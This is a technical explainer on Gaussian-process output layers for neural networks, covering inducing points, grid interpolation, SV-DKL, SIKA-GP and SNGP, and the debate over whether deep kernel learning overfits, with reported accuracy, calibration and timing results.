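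Even so, a GP with M inducing points predicts better than an exact GP trained on M examples, because all N examples influence q(u). Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence predicted the prices of apartments in England and Wales from latitude and longitude, with about 65,000 training examples. With 800 inducing points, the mean squared error in the normalised log price was 0.426, compared with an average of 0.510 for exact GPs fitted to random subsets of 800 apartments.

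The required M depends heavily on the number of input dimensions, D. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2020) proves that, for an RBF kernel and Gaussian-distributed inputs, M of order (log N)^D is enough to bring the approximation as close as desired to the exact posterior. The total time is then N(log N)^(2D)(log log N)², which grows somewhat faster than N.

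Ignoring the constant factor, (log N)^D for N = 50,000 is 117 in two dimensions but about 148,000 in five, which is more than N. The theorem therefore guarantees no saving for a 512-dimensional embedding at ordinary dataset sizes. But it gives a sufficient number of points, and embeddings that occupy only a few directions may need far fewer.

In *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attached a GP layer with 512 inducing points to a ResNet-34 with 512 features and fitted it to CIFAR-100. The model failed, with an accuracy of 1.04 per cent and an NLL of 4.605. This NLL is the natural logarithm of 100, so the model effectively gave every class a probability of 1 per cent. It still had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the comparison, 0.3 per cent, because its confidence of about 1 per cent matched its accuracy.

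Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of dimensions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of layer also failed on the handwritten digits of MNIST with only 16 features. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent with minibatches of 128 to 14.8 per cent with minibatches of 1,024. Difficulty optimising the layer probably contributed to both failures.

Inducing points can work with wide embeddings on other problems. *DTI-GP* (Bolgár, Millinghoffer and Antal, 2026) used them to predict whether a compound acts on a protein, with 512-dimensional embeddings and a dataset of 235,625 compound–protein pairs. For a typical protein, the model ranked an active compound above an inactive one 84 per cent of the time. This rose to 88 per cent on pairs where the model's standard deviation was below 0.05, so its uncertainty was informative. But its high probabilities were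 still overconfident, despite what Bolgár and colleagues call considerable effort to correct them.

### Interpolation on a grid

Wilson and colleagues used a different shortcut in 2015, a method called KISS-GP. It places the inducing points on a regular grid and estimates kernel values elsewhere by interpolating between nearby grid points:

K ≈ W K_grid Wᵀ

Each row of W holds the interpolation weights for one training example. With cubic interpolation in one dimension, only four weights in each row are nonzero, so W takes little memory however fine the grid is.

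The grid matrix K_grid is also highly structured. In one dimension, the kernel value depends only on how many steps apart two grid points are, so the first row determines the whole matrix. In several dimensions, the matrix is a Kronecker product of one such matrix per dimension, so a computer never has to write it out in full. For a fixed grid, training time then grows in proportion to N, and after some preparation the time for each prediction does not depend on N.

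The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten points per dimension make 100 points in two dimensions, 100,000 in five and 10¹²⁸ in 128. Fixing the total number of points instead leaves too few along each dimension. The method rarely works above five dimensions, and the networks in the 2015 experiments ended in two features.

An additive GP avoids the problem by giving each feature its own one-dimensional function and adding them up:

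f(x) = f₁(h₁(x)) + f₂(h₂(x)) + … + f_d(h_d(x))

With 129 grid points for each of 128 features, the total is 16,512 points. The functions cannot represent interactions between features, but the network's earlier layers can learn features that include them.

The additive form has a more serious drawback for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an embedding has two features and the training examples lie at (0, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 0). An additive function must satisfy

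f(5, 5) = f(5, 0) + f(0, 5) − f(0, 0)

If the three training values are known exactly, the additive GP's variance at (5, 5) is zero, even though the nearest training example is 5 units away. An ordinary RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 would give almost the full prior variance there. An additive GP gives high variance when a single feature is far from its training values, but it can give low variance to a new combination of values that each appeared in training.

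### Stochastic variational deep kernel learning

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, combined inducing points, grids and additive GPs in a classifier. An input passes through four stages:

1. The network computes a set of features.
2. Separate GPs act on small subsets of the features. In the experiments there were C features, each with its own GP.
3. A matrix of learned weights mixes the GP outputs into C logits. Classes that draw on the same GP have correlated logits.
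4. The softmax turns the logits into class probabilities.

Wilson and colleagues first train an ordinary network with the usual softmax loss. They then add the GP and mixing layers and train everything together on the ELBO. At each step, they draw one random sample of the values at the grid points, interpolate to get the GP values for the minibatch, and compute the gradient.

Their largest dataset covered 5.9 million US flights from 2008, with eight facts about each flight and a label for whether it was delayed. The table gives percentage accuracy for this and four other datasets.

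| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Plain network | GP on fixed features | SV-DKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delays | 5,934,530 | 2 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 7 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| Diabetes | 101,766 | 25 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| SVHN | 73,000 | 10 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.0 |

SV-DKL was the most accurate on every dataset, and most of the gain appeared only when the network and GP were trained together. But SV-DKL started from an already trained network and trained it further, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The networks were also weak by later standards. With a stronger network, ResNet-20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.1 to 91.0 per cent. Wilson and colleagues tested only 20 randomly selected ImageNet categories, where accuracy rose from 68.8 to 70.7 per cent.

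On the flight data, training took 0.53 hours for the plain network and 3.98 hours for SV-DKL. Part of the difference came from hardware, because the network trained on a GPU while the GP's parameters trained on a CPU. The earlier inducing-point classifier of Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani, which had no neural network, took about 11 hours and was about 67.5 per cent accurate. Wilson and colleagues copied both figures from the earlier paper, so the times are not a controlled comparison.

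The 2016 experiments did not measure ECE. NLL fell from 0.474 to 0.461 on the flight data and from 0.738 to 0.734 on CIFAR-10, but accuracy also rose, so the lower NLL is only weak evidence of better calibration.

### SIKA-GP and the Laplace kernel

In SV-DKL, drawing a sample takes time proportional to M^(1+1/D) for a GP on D features. With one feature per GP this is M², so a fine grid is still slow. Two later methods reduce this to M and then to about log M by switching to the Laplace kernel:

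k(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|)

Functions drawn from a GP with this kernel are continuous but jagged, while those from an RBF kernel are smooth. In one dimension, functions from this kernel also have the Markov property, which those from an RBF kernel lack. This means that once the function's value at a point is known, also knowing its values to the left doesn't help predict its values to the right.

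Deep Additive Kernel (DAK), a 2025 method by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, uses an additive GP with a Laplace kernel and a fixed grid for each feature. It approximates each one-dimensional GP as a weighted sum of M basis functions, with independent standard Gaussian priors on the weights. This makes the GP layer a Bayesian last layer, which has a distribution over its weights. The basis functions need no training, and a finer grid brings the approximation closer to the original GP.

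Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, make the calculation faster by using basis functions that are mostly zero. They scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and place M = 2^L + 1 evenly spaced points on that interval. Two basis functions cover the whole interval. The others are bumps arranged in L levels:

- Level 1 has one bump, centred on 1/2, which covers the whole interval.
- Level 2 has two bumps, centred on 1/4 and 3/4, each covering half of it.
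- Level 3 has four bumps, centred on 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, each covering a quarter. Every further level doubles the number of bumps and halves their width.

Bumps on the same level do not overlap, so an input activates at most one per level. With L = 3, a feature value of 0.3 activates the bumps centred on 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. The two functions that cover the whole interval are also active, which makes five out of nine. In general, at most L + 2 functions are active, which is roughly log₂ M. This means at most 9 are active on a grid of 129 points, and at most 12 on a grid of 1,025.

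The Markov property allows the bumps to be zero outside their own intervals. Once the function's values at both ends of an interval are known, its values outside the interval give no further information about its values inside. Each bump therefore only has to add the detail that coarser levels leave out. For a fixed grid, using these bumps adds no error to the approximation that DAK already makes.

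For 512 features and 129 grid points, one logit depends on at most 4,608 active weights out of 66,048. A formula based on rounding finds the active bumps for a whole minibatch at once, which suits a GPU. Training still stores and updates every weight, and the KL term includes them all.

### Assumptions behind the speed

SIKA-GP depends on the additive form because its bumps exist only in one dimension. It also uses a mean-field approximation, which treats all the weights as independent in the posterior and gives each its own mean and variance. This lets the computer sample only the active weights.

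The mean-field approximation can distort the variance. Suppose two weights have prior variance 1 and a training example gives their sum with noise variance 0.1. The exact posterior variance of each weight is 0.52, and the two are strongly negatively correlated because only their sum is well known. The mean-field approximation gives each a variance of 0.09.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
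|---|---|---|
| Uses both weights, like the training example | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Uses only one of them | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The mean-field variance is too high for the familiar input and much too low for the less familiar one. This regression example has only two weights, and it is unclear how large the effect is in a trained classifier. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior with correlated weights might perform better.

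Scaling the features with a fixed function that squeezes every possible value into the interval from 0 to 1 also limits the variance. An extreme value ends up near one end of the grid, close to ordinary large values, so the variance cannot keep rising as the original feature moves farther away.

### SIKA-GP on images and text

Zhao, Tuo and Tian compared SIKA-GP with DAK and SV-DKL on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with 128 features, and on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-34. The SIKA-GP and DAK layers had 129 grid points per feature. Every result is an average over three runs. "Fine-tuned" means they added the GP layer to an already trained ResNet-34.

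| Dataset and training | Model | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SV-DKL | 94.28 | 0.26 | 4.10 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAK | 94.53 | 0.28 | 4.34 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SIKA-GP | 94.78 | 0.27 | 4.06 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100, full | Plain network | 75.28 | 1.03 | 8.72 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100, full | DAK | 76.61 | 1.23 | 5.55 | 102.6 |
| CIFAR-100, full | SIKA-GP | 76.94 | 1.25 | 4.31 | 36.3 |
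| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | SV-DKL | 76.28 | 0.96 | 3.69 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | DAK | 76.13 | 0.99 | 4.18 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | SIKA-GP | 76.61 | 0.94 | 3.45 | 20.1 |

SIKA-GP trained about twice as fast as DAK on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as fast in full training on CIFAR-100, but it was still four times slower than the plain network.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the differences in accuracy and ECE between the three GP methods are small compared with the variation between runs. In the 2025 experiments, a plain ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.72 per cent and an ECE of 4.0 per cent, about the same as SIKA-GP. On CIFAR-100, full training with SIKA-GP halved the plain network's ECE but worsened its NLL, while fine-tuning improved both. The comparison does not include temperature scaling.

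Calibration also depends on the number of random samples per training step. In full training on CIFAR-100, raising this number from 1 to 20 cut SIKA-GP's ECE from 6.52 to 4.31 per cent and its NLL from 1.75 to 1.25, but increased the time per epoch from 21 to 36 seconds. Faster sampling can therefore improve calibration by allowing more samples in the same training time.

Switching to the Laplace kernel seems to reduce accuracy slightly. With fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, DAK reached 77.43 per cent with an RBF kernel and 76.13 per cent with a Laplace kernel. However, its ECE was higher with the RBF kernel (5.36 against 4.18 per cent). SIKA-GP did slightly better than DAK when both used the Laplace kernel. Since the two methods share an underlying approximation, the difference may come from chance or training details.

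The log M scaling may not matter much in practice, because increasing the grid from 5 to 1,025 points per feature barely improved SIKA-GP's results in a test on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 92.59 per cent with 3 points, 94.56 with 5 and 94.78 with 1,025. ECE was 4.17 per cent with 5 points and 4.06 with 1,025. If five points are enough, an ordinary dense calculation needs only five basis functions per feature, fewer than the nine that SIKA-GP activates on its usual grid. A fine grid might still help to detect unfamiliar inputs, which the test did not measure.

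For text, Zhao, Tuo and Tian added the GP layers to DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained on the 150 kinds of request in CLINC. They measured how well the entropy of the predicted probabilities separated these requests from out-of-scope ones. SIKA-GP had an AUROC of 0.859 and took 3.4 minutes per epoch, compared with 0.849 and 6.2 minutes for DAK and 0.841 and 9.4 minutes for SV-DKL. The standard deviation of each AUROC was about 0.008.

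All three models classified about 95 per cent of the in-scope requests correctly. Their ECE on the out-of-distribution test was nearly the same, at 5.41 per cent for SIKA-GP, 5.43 for DAK and 5.27 for SV-DKL. These ECE values are hard to interpret because the models have no correct label to give an out-of-scope request. The comparison also lacks a plain DistilBERT classifier, so it shows that SIKA-GP is faster than the other GP layers but not that a GP layer improves detection.

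### How time and memory grow with N

The table compares the methods for a single GP function and excludes the network. B is the minibatch size, and the random-feature row refers to a GP approximated by a linear model with R features, as in SNGP. The last two columns show the effect of increasing N from 50,000 to 1.28 million while M, R and B stay fixed. A larger dataset may need a larger M or R, so time can grow faster than the table shows.

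| Method | Time | Memory | Growth in time | Growth in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | N³ per training step | N² | 16,800 times | 655 times |
| Inducing points, minibatches | NM² + (N/B)M³ per epoch | M² + BM | 26 times | None |
| Grid interpolation, full dataset | N plus work on the grid, per training step | N + M | Up to 26 times | Up to 26 times |
| SIKA-GP, d features | dN log M + (N/B)dM per epoch | dM + Bd log M | 26 times | None |
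| Random features | NR² + R³ for the posterior | R² | Up to 26 times | None |

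## How does SNGP work?

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP, and Liu and colleagues extended it in 2022. SNGP approximates its GP with R random features, which turns the output layer into a frozen random layer followed by a trainable linear one. The rest of the network is ordinary, except that spectral normalization limits the size of the hidden layers' weights during training.

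### Random Fourier features

The output layer takes the embedding h(x), a vector of d numbers, and computes R features from it:

φ(x) = √(2/R) cos(W h(x) + b)

W is an R × d matrix of random numbers from a standard Gaussian, and b contains R random numbers between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed throughout training. The cosine acts on each of the R entries separately. The logit for class c is φ(x)ᵀβ_c, where β_c is a vector of R trainable weights. Most of the experiments use R = 1,024.

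The inner product of two feature vectors approximates the RBF kernel. For a single feature with random weights w and offset b, and two embeddings h and h′, a standard trigonometric identity gives

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The second term averages to zero over the random offset. The first averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) over the Gaussian weights, which is the RBF kernel with a² and ℓ both equal to 1. The inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is the mean of R such products, so it approximates the kernel value with a standard error of at most 1/√R, or about 0.03 for 1,024 features. Dividing the embedding by ℓ before computing the features gives a length scale of ℓ, and multiplying the features by a gives a kernel variance of a².

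If the weights β have independent standard Gaussian priors, the logits at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) between the logits at x and x′. The layer is therefore a GP whose kernel approximates an RBF kernel, but it has only R unknown weights per class, regardless of the number of training examples.

### Training

For two classes, one logit is enough, and p is the predicted probability of class 1. Training then has five steps:

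1. Draw W and b.
2. Train the hidden layers and β together by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is the NLL of the training labels.
3. At the start of the final epoch, set an R × R matrix P to the identity.
4. During that epoch, add p(1 − p)φφᵀ to P for each training example.
5. Invert P once, after the last example.

P is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance of β. The Laplace approximation sets P to the curvature of the loss at the best-fitting weights, with the prior contributing the identity matrix to P. For one example with label y, equal to 0 or 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − y, and the curvature is p(1 − p). The logit is φᵀβ, so the curvature with respect to β is p(1 − p)φφᵀ. With more than two classes, SNGP uses either one precision matrix per class or a single shared one.

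The matrix P requires little memory or computation. With 1,024 features, it occupies 4 MB, compared with 10 GB for the exact kernel matrix on CIFAR. Building P takes about 50 billion multiplications and inverting it takes roughly another billion, while each training step of an exact GP takes about 40 trillion operations.

The published experiments depart from the theory in two small ways. In theory, the hidden layers should stay frozen during the final epoch so that every example's features come from the same network. Liu and colleagues keep training them and report no significant effect, probably because the embeddings have nearly settled by then. The Gaussian prior should also add a penalty of ½‖β‖² to the loss, but they set it to zero in 2020.

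For a prior variance τ, P should start at the identity matrix divided by τ. The 2022 formula multiplies by τ instead, which gives the same result only when τ is 1.

For the CIFAR datasets, Liu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.04 or 0.08 and trained for 250 epochs instead of 200.

### Prediction

For a new input, the network computes the embedding and the features φ in a single pass. The output layer then computes

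mean = φᵀβ

variance = φᵀP⁻¹φ

With R features, computing the mean takes R multiplications per class, and computing the variance takes about R². For 1,024 features, that is about one million multiplications for the variance, while a large image network uses billions per image. The mean-field formula combines the mean and variance into class probabilities.

### Confident examples barely reduce the variance

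Suppose 1,000 training examples have the same feature vector u, of length 1, and the model gives each of them p = 0.9. Each example adds 0.09 to the precision in the direction of u, which raises it from its prior value of 1 to 1 + 90 = 91. A new input with the same features has a variance of 1/91, or 0.011. An input whose features are at right angles to u keeps its prior variance of 1.

The result depends heavily on p:

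| Predicted probability p | Weight of each example, p(1 − p) | Variance after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |

A thousand examples at p = 0.999 reduce the variance only as much as four examples at p = 0.5, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large logits.

SNGP's variance therefore depends on the predicted probabilities for the training examples as well as on distance from them. Large networks often fit their training examples with probabilities very close to 1, which narrows the gap in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, the variance on unfamiliar inputs is 91 times the variance on familiar ones at p = 0.9, but only twice as high at p = 0.999. The variance can also be lower among confusing training examples than among an equally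 large group of easy ones.

### Equivalence to a Gaussian process

Let Z be the N × R matrix with one row of features per training example, and D the N × N diagonal matrix of the weights p(1 − p). The precision matrix is then P = I + ZᵀDZ, and a standard result in linear algebra, the Woodbury identity, gives

φᵀP⁻¹φ = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + D⁻¹)⁻¹k*

where K = ZZᵀ contains the approximate kernel values between training examples and k* = Zφ contains those between the new input and the training examples. This is the variance formula of GP regression, except that each example has its own noise variance, 1/(p(1 − p)). An example with p = 0.9 counts as a measurement with noise variance 11, and one with p = 0.999 as a measurement with noise variance 1,001. The left side requires inverting an R × R matrix and the right side an N × N matrix, but the answer is the same.

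Far from the training data, the kernel values in k* shrink to zero, so the mean goes to zero and the variance returns to its prior level, k(x, x), as in an exact GP. Liu and colleagues prove that the class probabilities then become uniform or very nearly uniform. Their proof assumes that inputs far from the training data also have embeddings far from the training embeddings, and that the kernel values vanish with distance, as they do for an exact RBF kernel.

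With a finite number of cosines, the kernel values keep fluctuating around zero instead of vanishing, typically by about 0.03 for 1,024 features and 0.1 for 100. Liu and colleagues saw this effect in a one-dimensional regression test, where the random-feature GP closely followed an exact GP but had periodic ripples. In the same test, the mean of a GP with inducing points did not return to zero away from the data and depended on where the inducing points lay.

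These small fluctuations can add up over many training examples. Far from the data, the cosines have effectively random phases, so φ points in a random direction among the R available, and the variance is roughly the average over all of them. If the training data determine the weights in 100 of 1,024 directions and leave the rest untouched, the variance far away is about 0.90. If they determine 800, it is about 0.22. R therefore has to be well above the number of directions that the training data determine.

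### Choosing the settings

Liu and colleagues found that results were not very sensitive to the number of random features, R, and recommend a value between 512 and 2,048. They used 2,048 for the language model BERT and 1,024 elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, a more accurate type of random feature brought no meaningful improvement.

The length scale also has little effect, probably because the network can stretch or shrink its embeddings during training to suit the kernel. The default setting of 2.0 is the value of ℓ² in the 2020 kernel formula, so ℓ is about 1.4.

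Two optional steps come before the random features. Layer normalization shifts and rescales each embedding so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and a random projection can reduce the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues used both for their image models in 2020, with a projection to 128 dimensions, but later found that performance was not sensitive to either. However, if one embedding is ten times another, layer normalization removes the distance between them, and the Gaussian process gives both the same variance.

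The kernel amplitude has a much larger effect on the probabilities. A logit of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.999. The mean-field formula lowers this only to 0.997 when the variance is 1, the maximum for a kernel with amplitude 1, but to 0.75 when the variance is 100.

For a feature direction that appears in n training examples, the variance is

a² / (1 + a² n p(1 − p))

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.9, raising a² from 1 to 100 leaves this variance at 0.011 but raises the variance of an unseen direction from 1 to 100. The formula therefore shows that a larger amplitude mainly affects inputs that the training data cover poorly, although Liu and colleagues compare the amplitude to the temperature in temperature scaling because both rescale the logits.

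Liu and colleagues chose amplitudes of 0.001 for classifying bacterial DNA, 0.1 for CLINC, 1 for ImageNet, 7.5 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for CIFAR-10. The 2022 paper uses "kernel amplitude" for both a and a², so anyone reusing these values should check whether their code takes a or a².

### Exact covariance or a moving average

The exact method sums the contributions from one pass through the data. Software that updates P in every epoch must therefore reset it each time. Otherwise, after 100 epochs, P would include each example 100 times, mostly with features from outdated versions of the network. The code in TensorFlow's *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* resets the matrix at the start of each epoch.

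The alternative is a moving average, which updates P after each minibatch:

new P = m × old P + (1 − m) × (sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the minibatch)

Liu and colleagues set m to 0.999 and started P at 0.001 times the identity matrix. They used the exact sum for CIFAR and the moving average for larger tasks such as ImageNet. A moving average gradually discounts outdated features and also works for an endless stream of data.

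However, the two methods give different variances. The printed formula for the moving average converges to the contribution of a typical minibatch, although both papers describe it as converging to the sum over the whole dataset. Suppose every example has features u and p = 0.9, and each minibatch contains 100 examples. The moving average settles at a precision of 9 in the direction of u, whatever the size of the dataset. The exact precision would be 91 for a thousand examples and 90,001 for a million.

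The prior's share of the moving average also shrinks with each step. After 5,000 steps, about one pass through ImageNet in minibatches of 256, less than 1 per cent of the starting matrix remains. The precision in any direction absent from the data is then close to zero, so the variance there rises far above its prior level. Tuning the amplitude can compensate for a constant factor in the variance but can't restore the prior.

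Liu and colleagues note that the best amplitude seems to depend on the method used to compute the covariance. They recommend checking the moving average in small experiments first. The exact sum is safer when a full pass through the data is practical.

### Measured latency

In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured prediction times for BERT and for Wide ResNet 28-10, a large convolutional network. The ensemble had ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout used ten passes, and SNGP averaged ten samples of the logits instead of using the mean-field formula. The table gives the times in milliseconds per example.

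| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
| Spectral normalization only | 5.20 | 6.20 | 17.36 |
| GP layer only | 5.58 | 6.82 | 18.93 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP took 33 to 67 per cent longer than the plain network, but was five to six times faster than the ensemble.

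SNGP's overhead relative to a plain network is uncertain. Spectral normalization only rescales weights, so it need not add computation after training, yet it accounts for more than half of the measured overhead on all three datasets. The plain network was also a third slower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two networks differ only in the size of the last layer. Much of the measured overhead may therefore come from the software or the measurement conditions.

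### Software

TensorFlow's Model Garden, a collection of models and components, includes the layer under the name RandomFeatureGaussianProcess. Several of its settings, which TensorFlow's *tfm.nlp.layers.RandomFeatureGaussianProcess* documents, are easy to misread:

- `num_inducing` sets R, although the layer has no inducing points.
- `scale_random_features` applies the factor √(2/R). Turning it off multiplies the kernel variance by R/2, which is 512 for 1,024 features.
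- `gp_cov_momentum` selects the covariance method. A value of −1 gives the exact sum, and a positive value such as 0.999 gives the moving average.
- `gp_cov_likelihood` sets the weight of each example in P. The default is Gaussian, which replaces p(1 − p) with 1.

The last default changes the model considerably. With a weight of 1, a direction that appears in 1,000 examples has a variance of 1/1,001, no matter how confident the predictions are. The variance depends only on where the embeddings lie. This is closer to pure distance awareness, but it is no longer the Laplace approximation for a classifier. TensorFlow's tutorial keeps the default. The source code, as copied on Code Climate, also offers binary logistic and Poisson options but no softmax.

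In the tutorial, the layer returns the unadjusted logits and a covariance matrix for all pairs of inputs in the batch. The user takes the variances from the diagonal and applies the mean-field formula with a separate function.

Fortuna, a library from Amazon Web Services, has a version of the layer for the JAX framework. Fortuna's *Random Features* lists 1,024 features as the default, and the layer can return the variances alone, which saves memory on large batches. Edward2, the library that Liu and colleagues used, also works with JAX. CoCalc's *sngp jax.ipynb* adapts the TensorFlow tutorial to JAX. Google's Uncertainty Baselines repository contains the original training code for complete models on CIFAR and ImageNet.

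## Can training the network with the GP spoil its uncertainty?

The variance of a GP output layer depends on where the network places its embeddings, which depends on the training objective. Deep kernel learning trains the network to maximise the marginal likelihood, or the evidence lower bound (ELBO) that approximates it. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues wrote in 2015 that this objective adjusts the model's complexity automatically, without regularisation or cross-validation. However, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that this objective can cause worse overfitting than ordinary network training.

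SNGP trains on cross-entropy, so the dispute over the marginal likelihood does not directly apply to it. But feature collapse, in which the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same embedding, can occur with any GP output layer.

### The argument about the log determinant

The log marginal likelihood for regression has a data-fit term, −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and a complexity penalty, −½ log |K + σ²I|. A kernel that correlates the training examples more strongly has a smaller determinant and so a smaller penalty. In an ordinary GP, too much correlation worsens the data fit, so the two terms balance.

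Ober and colleagues examined this balance once training has found the best kernel variance a². Write K = a²K̂ and σ² = a²s, so that K̂ holds the correlations between examples and s is the noise relative to the kernel variance. With Q = yᵀ(K̂ + sI)⁻¹y, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = −Q/(2a²) − (N/2) log a² − ½ log |K̂ + sI| + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to a² to zero gives a² = Q/N. The data-fit term is then −Q/(2a²) = −N/2, whatever the kernel.

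Any difference in marginal likelihood between two fully trained kernels must therefore come from the complexity penalty, whose size is

(N/2) log a² + ½ log |K̂ + sI|

Ober and colleagues argue that training can't shrink a² much without harming the fit. The main way to raise the marginal likelihood is then to shrink the log determinant of K̂ + sI by correlating the examples. An RBF kernel has only a few adjustable numbers, which limits how far this can go. A network with thousands of weights can correlate all the examples, even those that have little in common.

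### Overfitting in small experiments

The simplest test used 200 training examples with one-dimensional inputs. The deep kernel was a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, followed by an exact GP. Its fit was jagged and swung wildly outside the range of the data, while an ordinary GP gave a smooth curve. A plain network with the same layers and number of training steps also overfitted, but less.

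The data-fit term settled near −100 in all five runs, which is the value derived for N = 200. Ober and colleagues checked two inputs, and the fitted kernel gave each a correlation of nearly 1 with every other input. Runs that ended with less correlation also had a lower marginal likelihood.

The classification experiment used 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, all of them at every training step. Every model started from the same trained network, and the GPs had 5,000 inducing points to keep the approximation error small. When the network and GP trained together, the loss was low but the model overfitted significantly. With the network fixed, the GP had the highest loss of the three models and the best test accuracy, by a small margin. Training the plain network further brought its loss close to zero without reducing test accuracy.

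Results on five tabular regression datasets were more mixed. On Boston house prices, a deep kernel trained on the full dataset at every step reached a log marginal likelihood of 2.47 per example, while one trained on minibatches reached an ELBO of 0.47. But the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test data was 67.6 with full batches and 1.1 with minibatches. An ordinary GP had the lowest ELBO, −1.66, and the best test NLL, 0.33.

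A plain network trained on full batches did even worse on Boston, with an NLL of 132.4. The full-batch deep kernel had a worse test NLL than the full-batch plain network on three of the five datasets and a better one on the other two. Adding a GP can therefore make overfitting worse, but it does not always.

### Batch size on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Ober and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 10 features and 1,000 inducing points. Training the network and GP together from scratch gave an accuracy of only 63 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a plain network. They therefore trained a plain network first and continued in three ways. The table gives the test NLL for each, averaged over three runs. Augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

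| Second stage of training | Batch of 100 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 100, augmented | Batch of 500, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, trained further | 2.30 | 2.88 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| GP on the fixed network | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Network and GP together | 1.13 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all three, at about 79 per cent without augmentation and 86 per cent with it. With batches of 100, joint training was slightly better than a GP on a fixed network. With batches of 500 it was clearly worse, even though its ELBO was higher.

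Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernel learning succeeds mainly because the noise from minibatches limits overfitting. But they kept the number of training steps constant, so the runs with batches of 500 made five times as many passes over the data. The extra passes may partly explain why those runs did worse, especially since the plain network also got worse.

Both GP models in the table also had a better NLL than the plain network with the same additional training. On CIFAR-10, joint training with large batches lost only part of the GP's benefit. However, the jointly trained model with large batches and augmentation had a worse NLL than the plain network before any additional training (0.84 against 0.70).

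### Averaging over network weights

Deep kernel learning averages over the GP's functions but uses a single set of network weights. Ober and colleagues tested a fully Bayesian version that averages over the weights as well. On the 200-example problem, they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow. The overfitting disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data was even larger than the ordinary GP's.

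This method is impractical for large datasets, so on CIFAR-10 they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each training step so that the weights approximate samples from the posterior. With 50 samples, the NLL was 1.11 and the expected calibration error (ECE) 13 per cent, compared with 1.13 and 15 per cent for joint training with batches of 100. This small gain requires storing 50 sets of weights and running the network 50 times per prediction.

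The gain was much larger for predicting a person's age from a photograph, where the test NLL fell from 4.74 to −0.42. But a plain network with the same sampling reached −0.39, so most of the improvement came from averaging over weights rather than from the GP.

### The 2025 reply

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the argument treats the best kernel variance as though it were fixed. In fact a² = Q/N, and Q depends on both the kernel and the targets. Substituting this value into the complexity penalty gives

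(N/2) log(Q/N) + ½ log |K̂ + sI|

Q is large when the correlations in K̂ do not match the targets. A data-fit term therefore reappears inside a logarithm and still penalizes kernels that correlate the wrong examples.

Two training examples are enough to check this. Let their correlation be ρ and the relative noise s be 0.1. The table compares equal targets (1 and 1) with opposite targets (1 and −1). A lower total means a higher marginal likelihood.

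| Targets | Correlation ρ | (N/2) log(Q/N) | ½ log determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Equal | 0.9 | −0.69 | −0.46 | −1.15 |
| Opposite | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Opposite | 0.9 | 1.61 | −0.46 | 1.15 |

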